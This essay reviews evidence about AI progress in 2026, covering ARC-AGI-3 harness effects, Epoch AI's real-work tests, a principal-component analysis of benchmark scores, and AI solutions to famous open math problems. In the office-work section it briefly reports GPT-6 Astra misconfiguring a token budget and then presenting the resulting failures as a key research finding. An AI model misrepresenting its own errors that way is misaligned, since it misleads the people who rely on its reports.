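The May essay named ARC-AGI as an example of a visual test that might still leave models room to improve. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. At launch, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored under 1%.

The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information carries over between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.

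In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. That title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's harness explains the last 37 points, but Astra got the first 63 without it, on a test where the leading models had scored almost nothing six months earlier.

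By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026) calls a "provider adapter" in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Eight months after the test's release, only the standard setup still leaves room for improvement.

Games were further from saturation, at least at their hardest settings. Epoch AI found that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. In Earthborne Rangers, the board game that models did not improve at with practice, they rarely tried new strategies. According to Epoch AI, one of the 32 possible deck types accounted for at least half of each model's exploratory games.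 Models struggled even when Epoch gave them a strategy guide.

MirrorCode also turned out to be further from saturation than Adamczewski had expected. On the podcast, his best guess was that models with a large enough budget could already rebuild every program of up to about 100,000 lines. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the benchmark in June, the best score was 56%, with models allowed to work on their own for weeks at a time.

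The clearest support for Burnham's claim comes from ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of Ho's experiment. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt per task and roughly the information a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

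A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised everything they produced if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch tested newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard for employees. The two models named in the title had the highest general capability scores of any Epoch tracks, so Adamczewski's gap between benchmarks and real work remained.

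These were a few tasks from a single employer, which also set the standard for judging them. The score may understate progress over time, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate that step in its daily work.

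## Whether AI ability extends beyond what was trained

### One score for many benchmarks

Whether a model with high test scores will also do well on tasks that weren't tested depends partly on why scores on different tests rise together. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it listed leading results on nineteen varied benchmarks. In his essay on "Claudiness" for Epoch AI, Burnham looked for a common cause of such broad gains.

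The starting point was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which then combined 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which resembles chess ratings. Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise as models near that difficulty. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, and one far above it scores close to 100%. The method can therefore compare models that never took the same tests. A model's ECI predicts its scores well, which would be surprising if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

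To see what this single number leaves out, Burnham applied principal component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the 12 benchmarks Burnham listed. So a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Burnham compared the remaining components with those found in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were small enough to be noise. These are the largest weights in the second component:

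| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks at a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

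Models that rank high on this component are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the list to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The top five models were all Claude models, hence the joke name "Claudiness". The bottom five were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore reflects a model's mix of strengths rather than its overall ability, and it may reflect traits of OpenAI's models as much as Anthropic's.

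One weakness of the analysis is that it relies on estimated scores. Burnham kept models with at least eight scores and estimated their missing scores from the five most similar models. The lists of large weights name 18 different benchmarks, so more than half the scores for a model with only eight real ones were estimates. If a Claude model's closest matches were other Claude models, a few real scores could have counted several times and exaggerated the company pattern. Another weakness is that the models came out over more than a year, when AI was improving at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills would seem to rise together.

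### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham offered two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on each ability separately.

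AI ability has at times seemed limited to what was trained and at other times seemed to extend beyond it. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of web text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether training one skill improved the others or developers had to train each skill separately. Burnham leaned slightly toward the second, "contingent" possibility because of "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. If improving one skill improved all the others, mathematics should have benefited more. Burnham considered this weak evidence and gave more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That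 spending isn't conclusive either, since training in those environments might also help with other tasks.

The analysis could also be read as evidence that abilities are not separate. If they were, companies with different priorities should produce models with very different profiles, and several large components should appear. Burnham found only one, plus a second barely distinguishable from noise. This could still happen in a contingent world if all the main developers had paid for roughly the same mix of skills. That is plausible, because they compete for many of the same customers and report results on the same tests.

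The distinction matters for forecasts because it affects how much data and computing power progress requires. In a contingent world, developers need more of both for every gain on every benchmark. Burnham doubted that there was any limit in principle to how many tasks they could add to the training distribution. He therefore predicted continued broad improvement, but only as long as growth and investment could fund it.

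### Evidence from 2026

Epoch also calculates versions of the ECI for mathematics and for software engineering. In May 2026, it reported that Claude models still did better at software and worse at mathematics than expected from their general scores. But the mathematics gap seemed to be narrowing, and was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The models may have improved at mathematics because of general progress or because Anthropic started to invest more in it, and the scores fit both explanations.

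The companies' models still had different strengths in September. GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score (166), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are similar in size to the gaps in general ability between the three leading models.

In the August 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Burnham speculated that gains in the ECI might come largely from models being able to reason coherently for longer, a shared ability that would help with almost any difficult task. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, and the logarithm of that length was closely correlated with the ECI until the measure saturated.

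Burnham also had some evidence that models can handle tasks they weren't trained for. They had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch doesn't name, although developers probably hadn't trained them on it. On MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, they did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Burnham concluded that their reasoning was "already quite flexible".

Neither test is very far from what models are trained to do. The logic of a program is much the same in any language, and a game puzzle has fixed rules and a definite answer. Burnham was less sure about tasks further from their training, especially those whose results are hard to check. But he did not rule out that models had reached a point where training in some areas makes them better at everything.

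Models did worse when they had to learn something new while working. Epoch tests this with EBR-bench, which uses Earthborne Rangers, the board game at which models hadn't improved with practice. A model's weights don't change between games, so it can improve only through the information it carries forward. Burnham thought this ability was important for safety because testing a system before release can't show its limits if it keeps learning afterward.

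### Open problems as a test of new ideas

Unsolved problems test more directly whether a model can go beyond its training, since it can't have learned a solution that nobody has found. In January 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath: Open Problems with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians who contributed them rated in advance how significant a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". This makes it harder to dismiss a problem as unimportant once AI has solved it.

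Each problem comes with a program that can check solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. Nobody knows of such a polynomial, but a computer could quickly check a candidate. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number, and the program tests it on numbers too large for a simple search to succeed. Requiring such checks excludes much of mathematics and may exclude problems that need new theory. In the first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the open problems and sometimes stopped trying after identifying a problem as unsolved.

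Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the second benchmark, which uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. These were about a tenth of the problems still unsolved in August. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean. By default it has one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours.

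GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Including the original run, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. It tried most of the others two to five times without success. Epoch called AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

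Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with new ideas. OpenAI's May 2026 solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find the central idea but reach its spending limit before finishing the formal proof.

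Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026, AI had also settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. But mathematicians' comments gave Burnham the impression that AI's insights so far were "the sort of things that humans can and do regularly come up with". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* similarly states that, as of July, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

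### Litt's forecasts and the results of autumn 2026

On an Epoch AI podcast hosted by Burnham and Anson Ho in January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed what would count as a new idea. His examples were an interesting new definition, a new theory, and a technique with no clear precursor in the literature. He had seen none of these from AI, and said the open problems it had solved were at about the level of an easy or medium IMO problem.

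Litt also expected AI's mathematical abilities to stay uneven. Models were good at proving inequalities, where they could explore examples with code, and poor at algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for something close in the literature and added a step or two. They also couldn't "make friends" with a new mathematical object by playing with it until they developed an intuition for it. This resembles the weakness Epoch later found with EBR-bench.

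Burnham said on the podcast that contributors' ratings of how much creativity each FrontierMath problem required did not correlate with which problems Gemini 2.5 Deep Think got right. Litt attributed this to models knowing far more of the literature than any person. A human might have to discover an intermediate result that a model already knows, so a problem that requires creativity from a human can be a test of memory for a model.

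Litt's forecasts were cautious:

- a 25% chance that by early 2030 AI could regularly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at a cost of about $100,000 each;
- a 15% chance that one of the existing approaches to the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within ten years;
- no Millennium Prize problem solved autonomously by AI within ten years. (These are seven famous problems with a $1 million prize for each.)

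The last forecast failed in less than eight months. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute makes it harder to say how much of the idea came from AI.

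In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help.

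These were part of a much larger wave of results. On December 2, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So skill at searching for counterexamples doesn't fully explain the wave.

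Many of the results came from a single OpenAI release on October 6, which covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they spanned most broad areas of mathematics and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each on average. Litt's doubts about the *Annals* and about particular fields now look much too strong. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, a collection of comments from Proofs and Prompts, Xiaolei Wu says the release settled almost all the major open problems in group theory.

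But the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions. That is a success rate of about 6%, similar to Astra's 5 out of 68 on the Erdős problems. The problem sets differ, and only Epoch required every proof to be in Lean, but both results suggest that in autumn 2026 AI was solving only a small share of the hard problems people gave it.

### How new the ideas are

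A famous problem can be solved without a new idea. The best-studied case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's October release also settled. It is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

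Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but OpenAI's proof relied on hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of those ideas for a different problem in number theory, and Dunn calls their appearance in the proof "unexpected" in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*.

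Leech and colleagues also saw little originality in the proof, although it includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with certain properties. The paper itself presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who described the result as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the full Riemann hypothesis).

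Roman Sauer described something similar to Proofs and Prompts. Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", even though the technique was familiar.

Burnham's August impression still fits these proofs, since people regularly combine known techniques, but little in it indicated how far such combinations could go. Litt had suggested in January that a new technique might just be a hundred existing ones put together, so the line between applying old ideas and having new ones may not be sharp. When Epoch AI launched its open problems, it listed several reasons to discount an AI solution, including heavy computation and reliance on an overlooked earlier result. It also said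 that adapting known results in new ways should not count against a solution, because much of mathematical research works like that. By this standard, the quasi-Riemann proof is a genuine advance.

It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work. The techniques were already in the literature, and developers can train models on many math problems with checkable answers. Such training could make a model very good at combining mathematical ideas without making it much better at, say, running an office.

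The other results may contain more. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers but made clear that mathematicians had yet to understand them all. One paper gives the model's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that researchers had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof takes a new route that doesn't need this definition, though it depends on two other new results from the same release.

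It is too early to judge the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released as about 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two leading Lean organizations confirmed the proof the next day and that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

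Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo that no human expert would have expected. Litt had used the same comparison in January, but said that automating a huge amount of casework wouldn't qualify, because people had already proved theorems that way with computers. Which description fits the Riemann proof depends on whether someone can extract a shorter argument from the code. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open who found the approach and how much of any new idea was Claude's.
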